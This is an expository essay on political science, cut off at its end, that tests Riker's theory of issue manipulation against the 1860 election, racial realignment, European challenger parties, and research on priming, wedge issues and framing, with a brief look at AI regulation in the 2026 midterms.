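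Riker opened *The Art of Political Manipulation* with this exchange. The best-known evidence that Lincoln planned the result comes from his law partner, William Herndon, whose account appears in Mr. Lincoln and Freedom's *Freeport, August 27, 1858*. Friends warned Lincoln that the answer would re-elect Douglas, and Lincoln supposedly replied that he was after "larger game". Herndon heard the story second-hand and doubted that Lincoln used those words, but he considered them a fair inference about Lincoln's aims.

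Lincoln's question could damage Douglas only if southerners did not already know his answer. *Mr. Lincoln and Freedom* quotes historians who think they did. Don Fehrenbacher notes that Lincoln had raised the same point in Chicago six weeks earlier, and another historian traces the question to Senator Lyman Trumbull in 1856. Benjamin Thomas suspects that Lincoln's more immediate target was the breach between Douglas and supporters of President James Buchanan, who were already working to defeat Douglas.

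That breach dated from the winter before, when Buchanan backed the Lecompton constitution, a proslavery charter for Kansas, and Douglas opposed it. Tindall and Shi (1999) observe in *Lincoln-Douglas Debates* that his opposition had already alienated Buchanan's southern allies. The fight also divided northern Democrats, and Freehling (2007) reports in *The Road to Disunion* that Buchanan won over 60% of those in the House. Southern delegates in 1860 therefore had ample reason to reject Douglas even without the Freeport debate, though it gave his enemies a useful quotation.

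### Who a majority preferred in 1860

When the Democrats met in Charleston in 1860, Douglas's supporters won the platform vote by 165 to 138. But Douglas failed to win two-thirds of the delegates in 57 ballots, so the rule that had stopped Van Buren also stopped him. At a second meeting, in Baltimore, most of the proslavery delegates walked out and nominated John Breckinridge of Kentucky. John Bell of Tennessee ran for the Constitutional Union Party, made up largely of former Whigs, on a platform that ignored slavery.

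Tabarrok and Spector (1999), in *Would the Borda Count Have Avoided the Civil War?*, examined who would have won under other rules. They asked 100 historians to estimate how each candidate's voters would have ranked the other three, and got 13 complete replies. They averaged these estimates and compared the result with Riker's. The Borda scores below are calculated from both sets of rankings, with three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third.

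| Candidate | Popular vote | Electoral votes | Borda points per 100 voters (historians) | Borda points per 100 voters (Riker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln | 39.8% | 180 | 153 | 164 |
| Douglas | 29.4% | 12 | 195 | 180 |
| Breckinridge | 18.2% | 72 | 81 | 93 |
| Bell | 12.6% | 39 | 171 | 163 |

In the historians' average, the largest group of voters (21.2%) ranked Lincoln first, then Douglas, Bell and Breckinridge. The next largest (18.6%) put Bell ahead of Douglas but otherwise agreed. Another 11.2% ranked Breckinridge first, then Bell, Douglas and Lincoln. The shares of the electorate that preferred Douglas to his two strongest rivals were as follows, with the historians' figure before Riker's:

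| Voters' first choice | Preferred Douglas to Lincoln | Preferred Douglas to Bell |
|---|---|---|
| Lincoln | 0 / 0 | 21.2 / 9.6 |
| Douglas | 29.4 / 29.4 | 29.4 / 29.4 |
| Breckinridge | 18.2 / 18.2 | 7.0 / 9.3 |
| Bell | 10.8 / 6.2 | 0 / 0 |
| Total (rounded) | 58.4 / 53.7 | 57.5 / 48.3 |

On the historians' figures, Douglas beats Lincoln and Bell about 58 to 42 and Breckinridge 79 to 21, so he is the Condorcet winner. On Riker's figures, there is a cycle in which Douglas beats Lincoln 54 to 46, Lincoln beats Bell 54 to 46, and Bell beats Douglas 52 to 48. The rankings Tabarrok and Spector print give margins of 3 to 9 points in these three contests, although they describe them as dead heats.

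Riker's cycle depends on a guess about which candidate Lincoln's voters ranked second. If just over 4% of them had preferred Douglas to Bell instead of the reverse, Douglas would have beaten every other candidate head to head. The conclusion that Douglas would have beaten Lincoln head to head is much more secure. Douglas needed about two-thirds of the Bell and Breckinridge voters to prefer him to Lincoln. Riker's estimates put that share at 79%, and the historians' put it at 94%.

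The most convincing lesson is that the voting rules worked against Douglas. Mackie (2003), in *Antebellum politics concluded*, agrees that pairwise comparison, the Borda count and a run-off would all have chosen him. Plurality voting ignored the second choices that favoured Douglas, and the Electoral College gave him 4% of the electors for 29.4% of the popular vote. Mackie sees no reason for defenders of democracy to defend the presidential election system, which he thinks was designed to be antimajoritarian.

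Under the actual rules, dividing the Democrats was probably not what elected Lincoln. Tabarrok and Spector cite a calculation that he would still have won if every vote against him had gone to one candidate, because he had outright majorities in enough free states. A united party might have campaigned differently and won some of those states, but the calculation makes the split look less decisive than Riker's account suggests. The question in Tabarrok and Spector's title, about avoiding the war, is not entirely serious. Tabarrok calls the example "somewhat tongue in cheek" in Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025), and Mackie thinks the South might have seceded even if Douglas had won.

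The rankings also do not show how slavery became the dominant issue. They describe voters after fourteen years of argument over the territories. To test Riker's claim about dimensions, we would need to know how the same people would have voted if slavery had been dormant.

Lincoln's victory doesn't require a second issue. About two-thirds of the voters in the historians' average have rankings that fit a single line, with the candidates in the order Lincoln, Douglas, Bell, Breckinridge and each voter preferring candidates closer to their own position. With four candidates on one line, a candidate near the middle can easily lose under plurality rule.

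### Causes that no politician controlled

Barry Weingast (1998) attributes the timing of the split to the loss of sectional balance in the Senate. Congress tended to balance new free states with new slave states, so the South kept half the seats in the Senate and could block antislavery measures that passed the House. The Wilmot Proviso passed the House twice but never passed the Senate. In 1850 California entered as a free state with no slave state to match it, leaving 16 free states to 15 slave states, and by 1860 the count was 18 to 15. On this account, slavery always threatened the Democratic coalition, but the balance contained the threat while it lasted. This explanation leaves room for strategy, since politicians had created the balance and could have tried to restore it. Unlike Riker's theory, it also explains why slavery split the coalition in the 1850s after failing to do so for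 decades.

Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal used their NOMINATE scores to trace the change in roll calls. In the 1830s and 1840s, votes on slavery mostly fell on a second dimension that cut across the economic division between Whigs and Democrats. That pattern broke down in the early 1850s, and slavery then became the main dimension of conflict. This fits Riker's description of one dimension replacing another, though we can't tell from it whether anyone planned the change.

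Much of the pressure came from outside Congress. Dred Scott, an enslaved man in Missouri, sued for his freedom in April 1846, four months before Wilmot introduced his proviso in the House. The gold rush drew settlers to California so quickly that by the end of 1849 it had a constitution banning slavery and was ready to become a state. Northern preachers and abolitionists had been campaigning for years, and people who escaped from slavery forced northern communities to decide whether to return them. Politicians could choose how to respond to these events, but none of them could have kept slavery off the political agenda for long.

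Some of the plans they did make went badly wrong. According to a biographer whom Tabarrok and Spector cite, Breckinridge accepted his nomination as part of a scheme by Jefferson Davis, later president of the Confederacy, to stop Lincoln. Under the plan, Breckinridge, Bell and Douglas would all withdraw in favour of a compromise candidate. Douglas refused, and Breckinridge felt honour bound to stay in the race, which left Lincoln's opponents divided.

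### Race and the New Deal coalition

In the 1930s Franklin Roosevelt assembled another Democratic majority, which included white southerners, northern workers and, increasingly, Black voters in northern cities. Race eventually divided it. *Issue Evolution* (Carmines and Stimson 1989) dates the change using roll calls, party platforms and voter surveys. Until the early 1960s, Republicans in Congress were on average at least as liberal on race as Democrats. Democrats became the more liberal party on race around 1964, when President Lyndon Johnson pushed the Civil Rights Act through Congress and his Republican opponent, Senator Barry Goldwater, voted against it. Voters noticed the difference, and over the following years their views and loyalties began to divide along the same lines.

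Eric Schickler (2016), in *Racial Realignment*, argues that the change began two decades earlier and below the national leadership. He looked at state party platforms, early opinion polls and petitions to bring civil rights bills to the House floor. By the mid-1940s, northern Democrats supported civil rights more than northern Republicans did. He attributes this to industrial unions, civil rights activists and Black voters who had joined the party. National leaders were slow to follow because they needed southern votes.

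The two accounts differ partly because they average over different people. Suppose a party has 100 southern members who score 0 on support for civil rights and 100 northern members who score 80. Its average is 40, below the 55 of a rival party whose members all score the same. If retirements and elections change the mix to 60 southerners and 140 northerners, the average rises to 56, above the rival's, though no member has changed position. So Carmines and Stimson can be right about a turning point in the national parties, and Schickler can also be right that northern Democrats had moved long before.

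Schickler's evidence is more damaging to Riker on the question of design. It is hard to credit national politicians with raising an issue that Democratic leaders spent two decades trying to contain. When northern Democrats voted for the Powell amendment in 1956, they were responding to existing pressure from constituents. Goldwater and later Republicans did exploit the split in the South, which is a kind of heresthetic, but others had created that split.

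### Challenger parties in Europe

Multiparty systems offer more cases, because small parties can raise new issues without first taking over a large party. *Political Entrepreneurs* (2020), by Catherine De Vries and Sara Hobolt, studies "challenger parties", which have not held government office. De Vries and Hobolt define issue entrepreneurship as raising a neglected issue and taking a position on it that differs from the mainstream. In their work on European integration, they combine expert ratings of how much a party stresses the issue with how far its position is from those of other parties. If the two numbers are multiplied, a party rated 8 out of 10 for its emphasis on Europe and 3 points from the average position scores 24. A governing party rated 3 for emphasis and 1 point from the average scores 3.

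They find that parties doing badly in existing left-right competition are more likely to become issue entrepreneurs, and that views on Europe matter more to such parties' voters. Challenger parties have also done much to raise immigration and the environment as issues. This is the best systematic support for Riker's idea that losers look for new issues, because it covers many parties over several decades rather than a dozen selected cases. It is weaker evidence that parties create voters' concern about an issue, because a party may stress Europe when its voters have already begun to care about it.

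The Alternative for Germany illustrates the difficulty. The party formed in 2013 to oppose the euro rescue policy and won 4.7% of the vote that year, just short of the 5% needed to enter parliament. In 2015 about a million refugees and other migrants arrived in Germany. By 2017 the party had turned to immigration, and it won 12.6%. Its leaders searched for an issue much as Riker would predict, but they did not cause the arrivals that made immigration a successful one.

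### Why most new issues fail

The issues that broke coalitions divided a party's own supporters. Slavery in the territories split the majority party so deeply that no position satisfied both wings once popular sovereignty was no longer vague. When the southern delegates walked out, Douglas lost the southern wing to Breckinridge, much as party D lost bloc S to a third party in the example of the 100 voters. De Vries and Hobolt likewise think issues do the most harm to established parties when they cut across left and right, because leaders who take a clear position lose some of their own supporters.

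It also matters whether the issue lasts, because a clever amendment can prompt a quarrel but can't keep it going for fifteen years. Carmines and Stimson contrast race with issues such as the Vietnam War, which aroused strong feelings but faded when the war ended. New territories and escapes by enslaved people kept reviving the dispute over slavery, as court cases and protests did with race. Carmines and Stimson also think an issue can reorganise the parties more easily if people can respond to it without much knowledge of policy.

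These features are easier to see in hindsight, so a researcher who wants to predict realignments would have to score issues when politicians first raise them, including issues that later faded, such as the Democratic dissidents' complaints about rivers and harbours.

Timing offers the best way to separate strategy from circumstance. Southern newspapers should have turned against Douglas in September 1858 if Freeport turned them against him, and during the previous winter if Lecompton did. For modern parties, regular polls can show whether concern about an issue rose before or after a party began to stress it, and whether it rose more where the party campaigned than in similar places where it did not. Private letters can establish intent, as they might for the group that chose Wilmot, but even when the hoped-for result followed, the plan may not have caused it.

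## Do campaigns change which issues voters weigh?

The conflicts over slavery and race reshaped the parties over decades, but an ordinary campaign lasts a few months. In the example of the 100 voters, party W wins once the voters in bloc N give issue 2 more weight than issue 1. Political scientists have studied for more than forty years whether campaigns and news coverage can change voters' weights like this.

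W's plan can also fail if voters change their positions, a possibility Riker's model leaves out. N's voters agree with W on issue 2, but they are used to voting for D. When W starts talking about the issue, they may notice that D takes the other side and decide that D is probably right. Their ideal point then moves from (0,0) to D's position, (0,1), and they vote for D however they weigh the two issues. If 26 of the 35 do this, W can't get more than 49 votes.

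### Two explanations for one pattern

Researchers often describe a voter's rating of a candidate as a weighted sum:

rating = starting point + b1 × (agreement on issue 1) + b2 × (agreement on issue 2) + …

Agreement is +1 if the voter and the candidate are on the same side and −1 if they are not. The researchers choose the weights, b1 and b2, that best fit the survey answers. If b2 is higher in October than in June, the campaign seems to have primed issue 2, leading people to give it more weight when they judge the candidate.

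The same rise can come from learning, in which voters find out where their party or candidate stands and adopt that position. Suppose 100 people rate Al Gore, the 2000 Democratic presidential candidate, from 0 to 100. Half like him and give him 70, and the other half give him 30. Each half splits evenly over a plan, opposed by Gore, to let workers invest some of their Social Security (public pension) taxes.

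With priming, everyone who opposes the plan raises Gore's rating by 4 points and everyone who favours it lowers his rating by 4. With learning, nobody's rating changes, but 5 of the 25 admirers who favoured the plan turn against it after finding out that Gore opposes it, and 5 of the 25 critics who opposed it come to favour it. The table gives Gore's average rating among the plan's opponents minus his average among its supporters.

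| Situation | Gap, by current view of the plan | Gap, by view before the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 0 | 0 |
| After priming | 8 | 8 |
| After learning | 8 | 0 |

A single survey after the campaign can measure only the middle column, where priming and learning look identical. Comparing Democrats only with other Democrats helps but does not solve the problem, because a Democrat who admires Gore is more likely to adopt his position than one who barely tolerates him. To fill in the last column, researchers need a panel survey, which interviews the same people more than once.

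### Evidence for priming

Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder did the best-known experiments on priming, collected in *News That Matters* (1987). *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (Iyengar, Peters and Kinder, 1982) reports two early ones. Residents of New Haven, Connecticut, answered a newspaper advertisement offering $20 and came to offices at Yale University on six consecutive days. They filled in questionnaires on the first and last days, and on the four days between they watched what they believed was the previous evening's network news. The researchers had inserted old stories about one national problem into these broadcasts.

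Viewers in the first experiment saw 18 minutes of stories about weak American defences over several days, and then moved defence from sixth to second in a list of eight national problems. The control group, which saw no such stories, did not change its ranking. To look for priming, the researchers also measured the correlation between people's ratings of President Jimmy Carter on one problem and their ratings of his overall performance, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

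| Stories inserted | Correlation, viewers who saw them | Correlation, other viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Defence (November 1980) | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Defence (February 1981) | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Pollution (February 1981) | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Inflation (February 1981) | 0.63 | 0.39 |

All four differences are in the direction that priming predicts. But each group that saw the stories had only 13 to 15 people, and only the 1981 defence result is too large to be easily explained by chance. In the 1980 experiment, the result for ratings of Carter's competence was the opposite of what priming predicts, with a correlation of 0.03 among people who saw the defence stories and 0.58 among those who did not. The viewers were also judging a president who had already lost his election, so the stories could not have changed their votes.

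Viewers completed the final questionnaire 24 hours after the last broadcast, so the effect lasted at least a day. Viewers who knew more about politics were more likely to argue mentally with the stories, and viewers who did so changed their view of a problem's importance less.

A political scandal allowed a test outside the laboratory. In November 1986 the public learned that officials in Ronald Reagan's administration had secretly sold weapons to Iran and sent some of the money to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The National Election Study, a large academic survey, was already under way. In *Altering the Foundations of Support for the President Through Priming*, Krosnick and Kinder (1990) compared people interviewed before and after the news. They found that opinions on intervention in Central America counted for more in ratings of Reagan after the disclosure, and that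 the change was larger among people who knew little about politics than among experts.

The scandal was real and the sample was national, but the study interviewed different people before and after the news. People who lost faith in Reagan because of the scandal might then have turned against his Central America policy, which would produce the same result.

Campaigns act as if priming works. Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro (1994) studied the private polls that Louis Harris conducted for John F. Kennedy's 1960 presidential campaign, using records, interviews and a statistical comparison of the polls with Kennedy's public statements. They concluded that Kennedy stressed popular positions, such as medical care for the elderly, partly to make voters see him as an energetic leader. This is good evidence of intent, which is often missing from Riker's stories, but it doesn't show that voters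 changed their weights. Kennedy won the popular vote by less than 0.2 percentage points, so priming could have mattered even if its effect was too small for polls to detect.

### What happens when researchers follow the same voters

*Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* (Lenz 2009) used panel surveys to re-examine four supposed cases of priming. One was the Social Security dispute of 2000, in which George W. Bush, the Republican candidate, proposed the investment plan and Gore attacked it. Richard Johnston, Michael Hagen and Kathleen Hall Jamieson had concluded that the campaign primed the issue, because people's views on it predicted their votes better as the campaign went on.

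Lenz grouped people by the views they had reported earlier, as in the last column of the table on Gore's ratings, and found little sign that those views had come to matter more. Instead, people learned from the campaign where Bush and Gore stood, then often adopted the position of the candidate they already preferred.

In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Lenz extended the argument to more cases and found an important exception, the economy. According to Magazinnik's lecture slides *The Rational Voter?*, he found that people judged the president more by the economy when it became more prominent, but he found no such effect for ten policy issues. Voters who changed their minds about a leader's performance also changed their minds about the leader, but voters who changed their minds about a policy did not.

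Zaller says Lenz offers perhaps the most "ironclad" evidence so far that presidents and candidates can lead their supporters' opinions. But he sees a problem for his own account of opinion too, because people who adopt their party's position during a campaign don't then vote on it, and may only be repeating the party line. He adds that Lenz studied only a few cases over short periods, and that supporters may come to care about their party's positions after several years.

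If Lenz is right, raising a policy issue is a poor way to break a majority, because many of the voters it is supposed to split will change their minds about the policy instead. Emphasizing the economy works better, but it is a different kind of maneuver. Nearly everyone wants a good economy, so the issue divides voters by how well they think the government has done, not by what they want.

Lenz also gave a simpler illustration in YouGov's *Informed voters should see psychiatrists* (2012). Only about 60% of people polled knew that Barack Obama and the Democrats favoured abortion rights more than Mitt Romney and the Republicans did. Among those who knew, 74% of people who wanted abortion always to be legal approved of Obama's handling of the war in Afghanistan, compared with 14% of people who wanted abortion never to be legal. The pattern disappeared among people who did not know.

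Lenz thinks such a gap can only mean that voters are changing their opinions to match their candidate's. But people who follow politics closely may also have chosen a party that suits them on both issues, or have taken both views from the same friends, churches or news programmes. A single survey can't separate these explanations, a criticism Lenz also made of the research on priming.

### Which voters and which opinions

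Unlike a voter who already supports Gore, an undecided voter has no candidate to follow. Matthews (2017), in *Issue Priming Revisited*, notes that Lenz's analyses largely leave out people who, in at least one interview, did not name a major party as their choice. When he included them, using surveys from six national elections, he found clear evidence that campaigns prime policy issues. Undecided voters are a minority, but a small group can change the result, just as party W needed only 11 voters from bloc N. Lenz and Matthews can both be right if most voters follow their party and a smaller group reweighs the issues.

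In experiments on presidential approval, people's overall opinion of a president can also shape how they judge him on an issue. People who dislike a president may watch a story about defence and decide that he must be doing badly on defence too, which researchers call projection. Hart and Middleton (2014), in *Priming Under Fire*, tested both explanations in a survey experiment and concluded that judgments of the president on an issue changed his overall rating, not the reverse. Their result supports Iyengar and Kinder without contradicting Lenz, who also found priming on how well a president handles a problem.

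*Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions* (Tesler 2014) is the most useful attempt to reconcile the findings. Michael Tesler argues that news and campaigns prime firmly held opinions and change weakly held ones. People usually hold their party loyalty, religious commitment and feelings about social groups more firmly than their views on particular policies. A campaign about welfare might therefore change someone's opinion of a particular welfare bill, while their feelings towards the poor stay the same but have more influence on their vote. Tesler supports this with a review of earlier studies and five new cases.

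Opinions on abortion are unusually firm, and Zaller describes what happened to them when the parties took opposite sides. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels used interviews with the same Americans in 1982 and 1997. People's answers on abortion in the two years correlated at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 for party loyalty. The correlation between abortion views and party rose from 0.07 to 0.22, and from 0.04 to 0.36 among the best informed. Achen and Bartels concluded that women, who knew and cared more about the issue, tended to change party, while men were more likely to change their views to fit their party. Parties can much more easily teach voters a position on an issue such as Social Security investment accounts, which few voters had thought about before 2000.

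Panel surveys have their own weakness, because many people answer the same question differently from one interview to the next. Suppose one person in five mistakenly gives the answer opposite to their real view on Social Security in the first interview. Then the gap of 8 points that priming should leave in the last column shrinks to 4.8, and a small survey could miss it. Lenz's failure to find priming is therefore stronger evidence against large effects than against small ones. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking about the issue twice before the campaign starts and averaging the answers.

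Asking people how important an issue is to them doesn't solve this problem. Zaller shows that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the budget deficit very important in 2007, under Bush, but that Republicans were more likely to do so by 2011, under Obama. The weight people say they give an issue evidently follows their party too. Robison's *Does Issue Importance Predict Learning about Candidates?* found little evidence, in a 2008–2009 panel of Americans, that calling an issue important led people to learn more about where the candidates stood on it.

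### Wedge issues and cross-pressured voters

A wedge issue is one that a politician raises because it divides the opponent's supporters. Its targets are cross-pressured voters, who disagree with their own party on an issue they care about. In *The Persuadable Voter* (2008), D. Sunshine Hillygus and Todd Shields argue that the people a campaign can win over are often cross-pressured partisans rather than uninformed independents.

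Hillygus and Shields found that most partisans disagree with their party on at least one issue, but the share depends on how many issues the survey covers. If partisans disagreed with their party on one issue in five, and each disagreement were independent of the others, 67% would disagree on at least one of five issues and 89% on at least one of ten. Some of these disagreements would also be careless answers. The partisans who matter to a campaign are the smaller number whose disagreement is firm and important enough to affect their vote.

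Cross-pressured partisans were more likely than others to vote for the opposing party, especially where the campaign was intense. But Lenz's work suggests that some people may decide to desert their party first and then adopt the other side's policies, in which case they would look cross-pressured because they were defecting. The link with campaign intensity doesn't rule this out, since people also learn more about the candidates' positions in hard-fought races. As with Social Security, the convincing evidence would be disagreement with their party that people reported before the campaign began.

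Gay marriage, the most famous wedge issue of that period, seems to have won Bush few votes in 2004, although many commentators credited it with his re-election. In a 2005 article, Hillygus and Shields found that gay marriage and abortion mattered much less to voters than the war in Iraq, the economy and terrorism. The two issues had almost no effect among independents or in closely fought states.

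### Raising an issue with only some of the voters

Most issues that divide the other party also divide the candidate's own. Suppose 200 of the opponent's supporters and 150 of the candidate's own disagree with their party on immigration. If the candidate talks about it on television and one in ten of these people switches sides, the candidate gains 20 voters and loses 15. If the candidate instead sends letters only to the 200 and the same share switches, the candidate gains 20 and loses none.

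Hillygus and Shields argue that voter databases let campaigns raise different issues with different voters on a large scale. In 2004 the presidential campaigns raised many more issues in direct mail than in television advertisements, and the mail was more likely to include divisive ones. Riker's herestheticians had to change the subject for everyone at once. Magnuson, for example, could not have talked about the Senate's powers to some senators and nerve gas to others without the rest hearing. A candidate who sends different letters to different voters can win a majority whose members never considered the same choice, which makes it even harder to say what the winner has a mandate to do.

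The method depends on knowing who disagrees with what. In *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (2013), Eitan Hersh and Brian Schaffner ran survey experiments in which candidates appealed to particular groups. People rarely preferred an appeal aimed at their own group to a general message, and people outside the group penalised the candidate enough to cancel any gain. If a letter wins 2 votes for every 100 recipients it suits and loses 4 for every 100 it doesn't, the campaign's list must be more than two-thirds accurate for the letter to gain votes overall. The candidates were imaginary, and voters may penalise real ones less for mail they barely read, though the gains would probably shrink too.

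In multiparty systems, raising a divisive issue can also hurt a party's chances of joining a government. *Exploiting the Cracks*, by Marc van de Wardt, Catherine De Vries and Sara Hobolt (2014), examines how much attention parties in 14 Western European countries gave to European integration between 1984 and 2010. The issue divided many governing parties, so any opposition party could have used it against them. But opposition parties that regularly join governments tended to hold back, since they might need those rivals as partners after the next election. Parties that had never governed had less to lose and used it more. This is an exception to Riker's expectation that losers will look for a new issue, since a party that expects to share power soon may prefer not to raise one.

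### AI in the 2026 midterms

Artificial intelligence has some of the features of a wedge issue in the United States. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that about half of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, almost the same share as among Democrats. Republican leaders also disagree over preemption, in which federal law stops states from making or enforcing their own rules. President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, while Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, defended states' right to pass them.

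An issue that divides a party is not necessarily a wedge. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Almost every Republican senator can now point to a vote that people worried about AI would like, which protects them much as moving to bloc N's position protected party D. Democrats can attack Trump's order, but they have a harder time using it against a senator who voted to let states regulate AI.

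Tesler's account suggests another obstacle. Few people have long-standing opinions about AI regulation, so a Republican who hears that Trump opposes state laws may well come to oppose them too. Concerns about children or jobs are probably firmer, so a campaign that linked AI to them would have a better chance of changing votes.

Americans vote on 3 November 2026, so nobody can yet say whether the issue of AI changed any votes. An exit poll in which people worried about AI favour Democrats would not show that it did, for the same reason that a single survey could not settle the Social Security case. A useful study would have asked people about AI regulation at least twice in the spring and would interview them again after the election, including those who were undecided or didn't vote. If voters gave AI more weight, their spring opinions on regulation should predict who changed their vote,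 even among people who started with the same party loyalty and the same opinion of Trump. If learning explains the pattern, people's spring opinion of Trump should predict who changed their minds about AI.

Even that would not prove that the campaign caused the change, because people who see more advertisements about AI may already care more about it. Researchers could solve this by working with a campaign to send letters about the issue to randomly chosen households. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in defections from 10% to 12%, the experiment would need about 3,900 cross-pressured people in each group, all of whom answer questions before and after the letters.

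It would also have to rely on people's own reports of a secret vote. If researchers chose whole precincts at random, they could use official results instead, but they could not tell from those results which voters had switched. A study that also surveyed voters in the chosen precincts could check the reported votes against the official results and measure how much weight the letters had added.

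## Do frames hold up against rival frames?

A campaign that sends mail about an issue only to receptive voters hopes the other side won't respond. In a public contest the other side usually does, but most early framing experiments did not include a competing frame.

### The power of a single frame

The best-known demonstration of framing is *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997). College students saw one of two local news reports about a rally by the Ku Klux Klan, the white supremacist group. One report treated the rally as a question of free speech, the other as a disruption of public order. Students who saw the free speech report were more tolerant of the Klan. A second experiment, with a simulated electronic news service, gave the same result.

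The researchers also tested why the frames worked. In Zaller's model, a frame makes some considerations come to mind more easily. Psychologists call this accessibility and often measure it by how quickly people react to related words. Nelson and colleagues found that the reports changed how important people thought public order was, but not the relative accessibility of free speech and public order. In the expectancy-value formula, this is a change of weight, but a rival can dispute it because it involves a judgment about what matters.

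Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) found that a single frame can have a large effect. They asked people whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a political rally. When the question mentioned the importance of free speech, 85% said yes. When it mentioned the risk of violence, 45% did. The change of frame turned a large majority into a minority, and the gap is almost as wide as the one between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor".

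### When people hear both sides

Sniderman and Theriault then gave other people both considerations in the same question. These people tended to take the side that fitted the values they already held. Adding a second voter to the earlier example shows how this can happen. Anna, the original voter, rates a rally +4 on free speech and −6 on safety, while Ben rates it +6 and −4. As before, a single frame raises the weight on its own consideration to 0.7. We assume that two opposed frames leave the weights equal.

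| Frames heard | Weight on speech | Weight on safety | Anna's attitude | Ben's attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free speech only | 0.7 | 0.3 | +1 | +3 |
| Safety only | 0.3 | 0.7 | −3 | −1 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | +1 |

Anna and Ben agree when they hear only one frame, and whoever chose that frame decides what they agree on. When they hear both, they disagree in line with their own values. Sniderman and Theriault concluded that experiments with only one frame exaggerate how easily elites can lead the public.

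The last row assumes that the two frames are equally strong. Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) dropped that assumption. In their main experiment, people read about a proposal to limit urban growth, with different combinations of arguments for and against it. The strong argument for the plan was that it would preserve open space, and the strong argument against it was its economic cost. The weak arguments were that it would build a sense of community (for) and that the issue was too complicated for voters to decide (against).

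People who saw both strong frames ended up with opinions close to those of people who had seen no frame. A strong frame outweighed a weak one, and showing a frame a second time added little. A weak frame could even push people towards the stronger argument on the other side.

This counts against trying to win by sheer volume of messages, and it supports Drew and colleagues' objection to Riker's principles about campaign themes. But Chong and Druckman showed everyone in a given group the same arguments, which no campaign can do.

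### What makes a frame strong

Chong and Druckman measured the strength of each argument before the experiment by asking a separate group of people to rate how effective it was. They called the highly rated arguments strong.

Defining a strong frame as one that people find persuasive is partly circular, since we would then expect strong frames to persuade. The pretest avoids the worst form of this problem because the ratings come from people outside the experiment and are collected before anyone sees the results. A frame that rated well could still have failed. The definition also doesn't imply that repetition adds little or that a weak frame can backfire.

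A milder version of the objection still holds. The ratings identify a strong frame but don't explain why it is strong, so a campaigner writing a new one learns only that she should test it first. Riker's theory of new issues had the same gap. Kevin Arceneaux (2012) offered part of an explanation when he found that arguments are more persuasive if they appeal to known biases, such as the tendency to fear a loss more than one values an equal gain. If that is right, the side with the better reasons won't necessarily win a contest between frames, and Chong and Druckman warn against equating a frame's strength with its merit.

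### Who is speaking

Druckman (2001) tested whether a frame's effect depends on its source. Some people read about a Klan rally in an article attributed to the *New York Times*, and others read one attributed to the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid. In a second test, on aid to the poor, the frame came from either Colin Powell, the retired general, or Jerry Springer, the host of a rowdy talk show. The frames from the *Times* and Powell changed opinions, but those from the *Enquirer* and Springer did not.

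The sources differ in more than credibility. People may trust a newspaper because it is accurate or because they think it shares their politics. To separate the two, *When Do Sources Persuade?* used a preregistered experiment that invented a news outlet and tried to change how credible people thought it was. There was some sign that credibility helped on the more partisan topic and none on the other. Druckman's comparison of a respected source with a ridiculous one may therefore overstate how much ordinary differences in trust matter.

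In the two survey experiments in *Who Said What?* (Hartman and Weber, 2009), frames worked when the source's ideology matched the reader's and failed when it did not. With a matching source, liberals and conservatives were as willing to oppose a Klan rally on public safety grounds as to support it on free speech grounds. The evidence was less clear when people saw competing frames at the same time.

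If the matching effect carries over to debates, a voter may hear both sides and still be influenced by only one. Suppose Anna, a liberal, hears the free speech argument from a liberal senator and the safety argument from a conservative one. If she discounts the conservative's argument, her weights will be close to those in the first row of the table.

### Time and conversation

Framing effects also fade. Druckman and Kjersten Nelson (2003) gave people articles about limiting campaign donations that stressed either the danger to free speech or the influence of special interests. The articles changed opinions at first, but the effect was gone ten days later. Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese (2011) found effects that lasted longer, in some cases up to two weeks, so the effects don't all fade at the same rate.

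Because the effects of frames decay, the order in which people hear them matters. Chong and Druckman (2010) found that when people heard opposing frames some time apart, many gave more weight to the latest one, though those who had formed a firm opinion on hearing the first were more likely to keep it. Suppose a frame moves support by 8 points and loses half its effect every five days. If one side's frame reaches voters ten days before the election and an equally strong rival frame reaches them one day before, about 2 points of the first effect and 7 of the second remain on election day. The later side gains a net 5 points, whereas the two frames would have cancelled out if voters had heard them together. A politician therefore does best to raise a new issue late, as long as the other side has no time to reply.

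Druckman and Nelson also had some participants discuss the donation limits in small groups. The framing effect persisted when everyone in a group had read the same article, but disappeared when the group mixed readers of the two articles. Conversation helps when it brings in the other frame, so people who talk politics only with those who follow the same news will miss that benefit.

Most people also choose their news, so they can miss a rival frame even when it is on the air. In September 2020 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative channel, to watch its rival CNN for a month. The viewers learned about events that Fox had covered less, and some of their attitudes became more moderate, but most of the change faded once the payments stopped and they went back to their usual channel.

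### Issues people already know

Few participants in these experiments had thought much about urban growth plans or donation limits. In *Reality Bites*, Bechtel and colleagues (2015) tested whether framing works on issues that voters are already arguing about, using a survey experiment during a highly politicised Swiss referendum on immigration policy. Voters responded to the frames, and to cues about where the parties stood, by moving further towards their own party's side, whichever way the frame or cue pointed. Someone whose party backed the measure could become more supportive after reading an argument against it.

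A politician who raises such an issue to split the other party may therefore strengthen that party's hold on its voters.

The Swiss result has a second possible explanation, which Druckman and Thomas Leeper (2012) call pretreatment. People in a heated campaign have heard the main frames many times before a researcher shows them one, so the experiment measures only the effect of hearing it again. If repetition adds little, a weak result could mean that the frame never had an effect or that it had its effect weeks earlier. Researchers would have to begin their study before the campaign to tell which.

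### Party cues against frames

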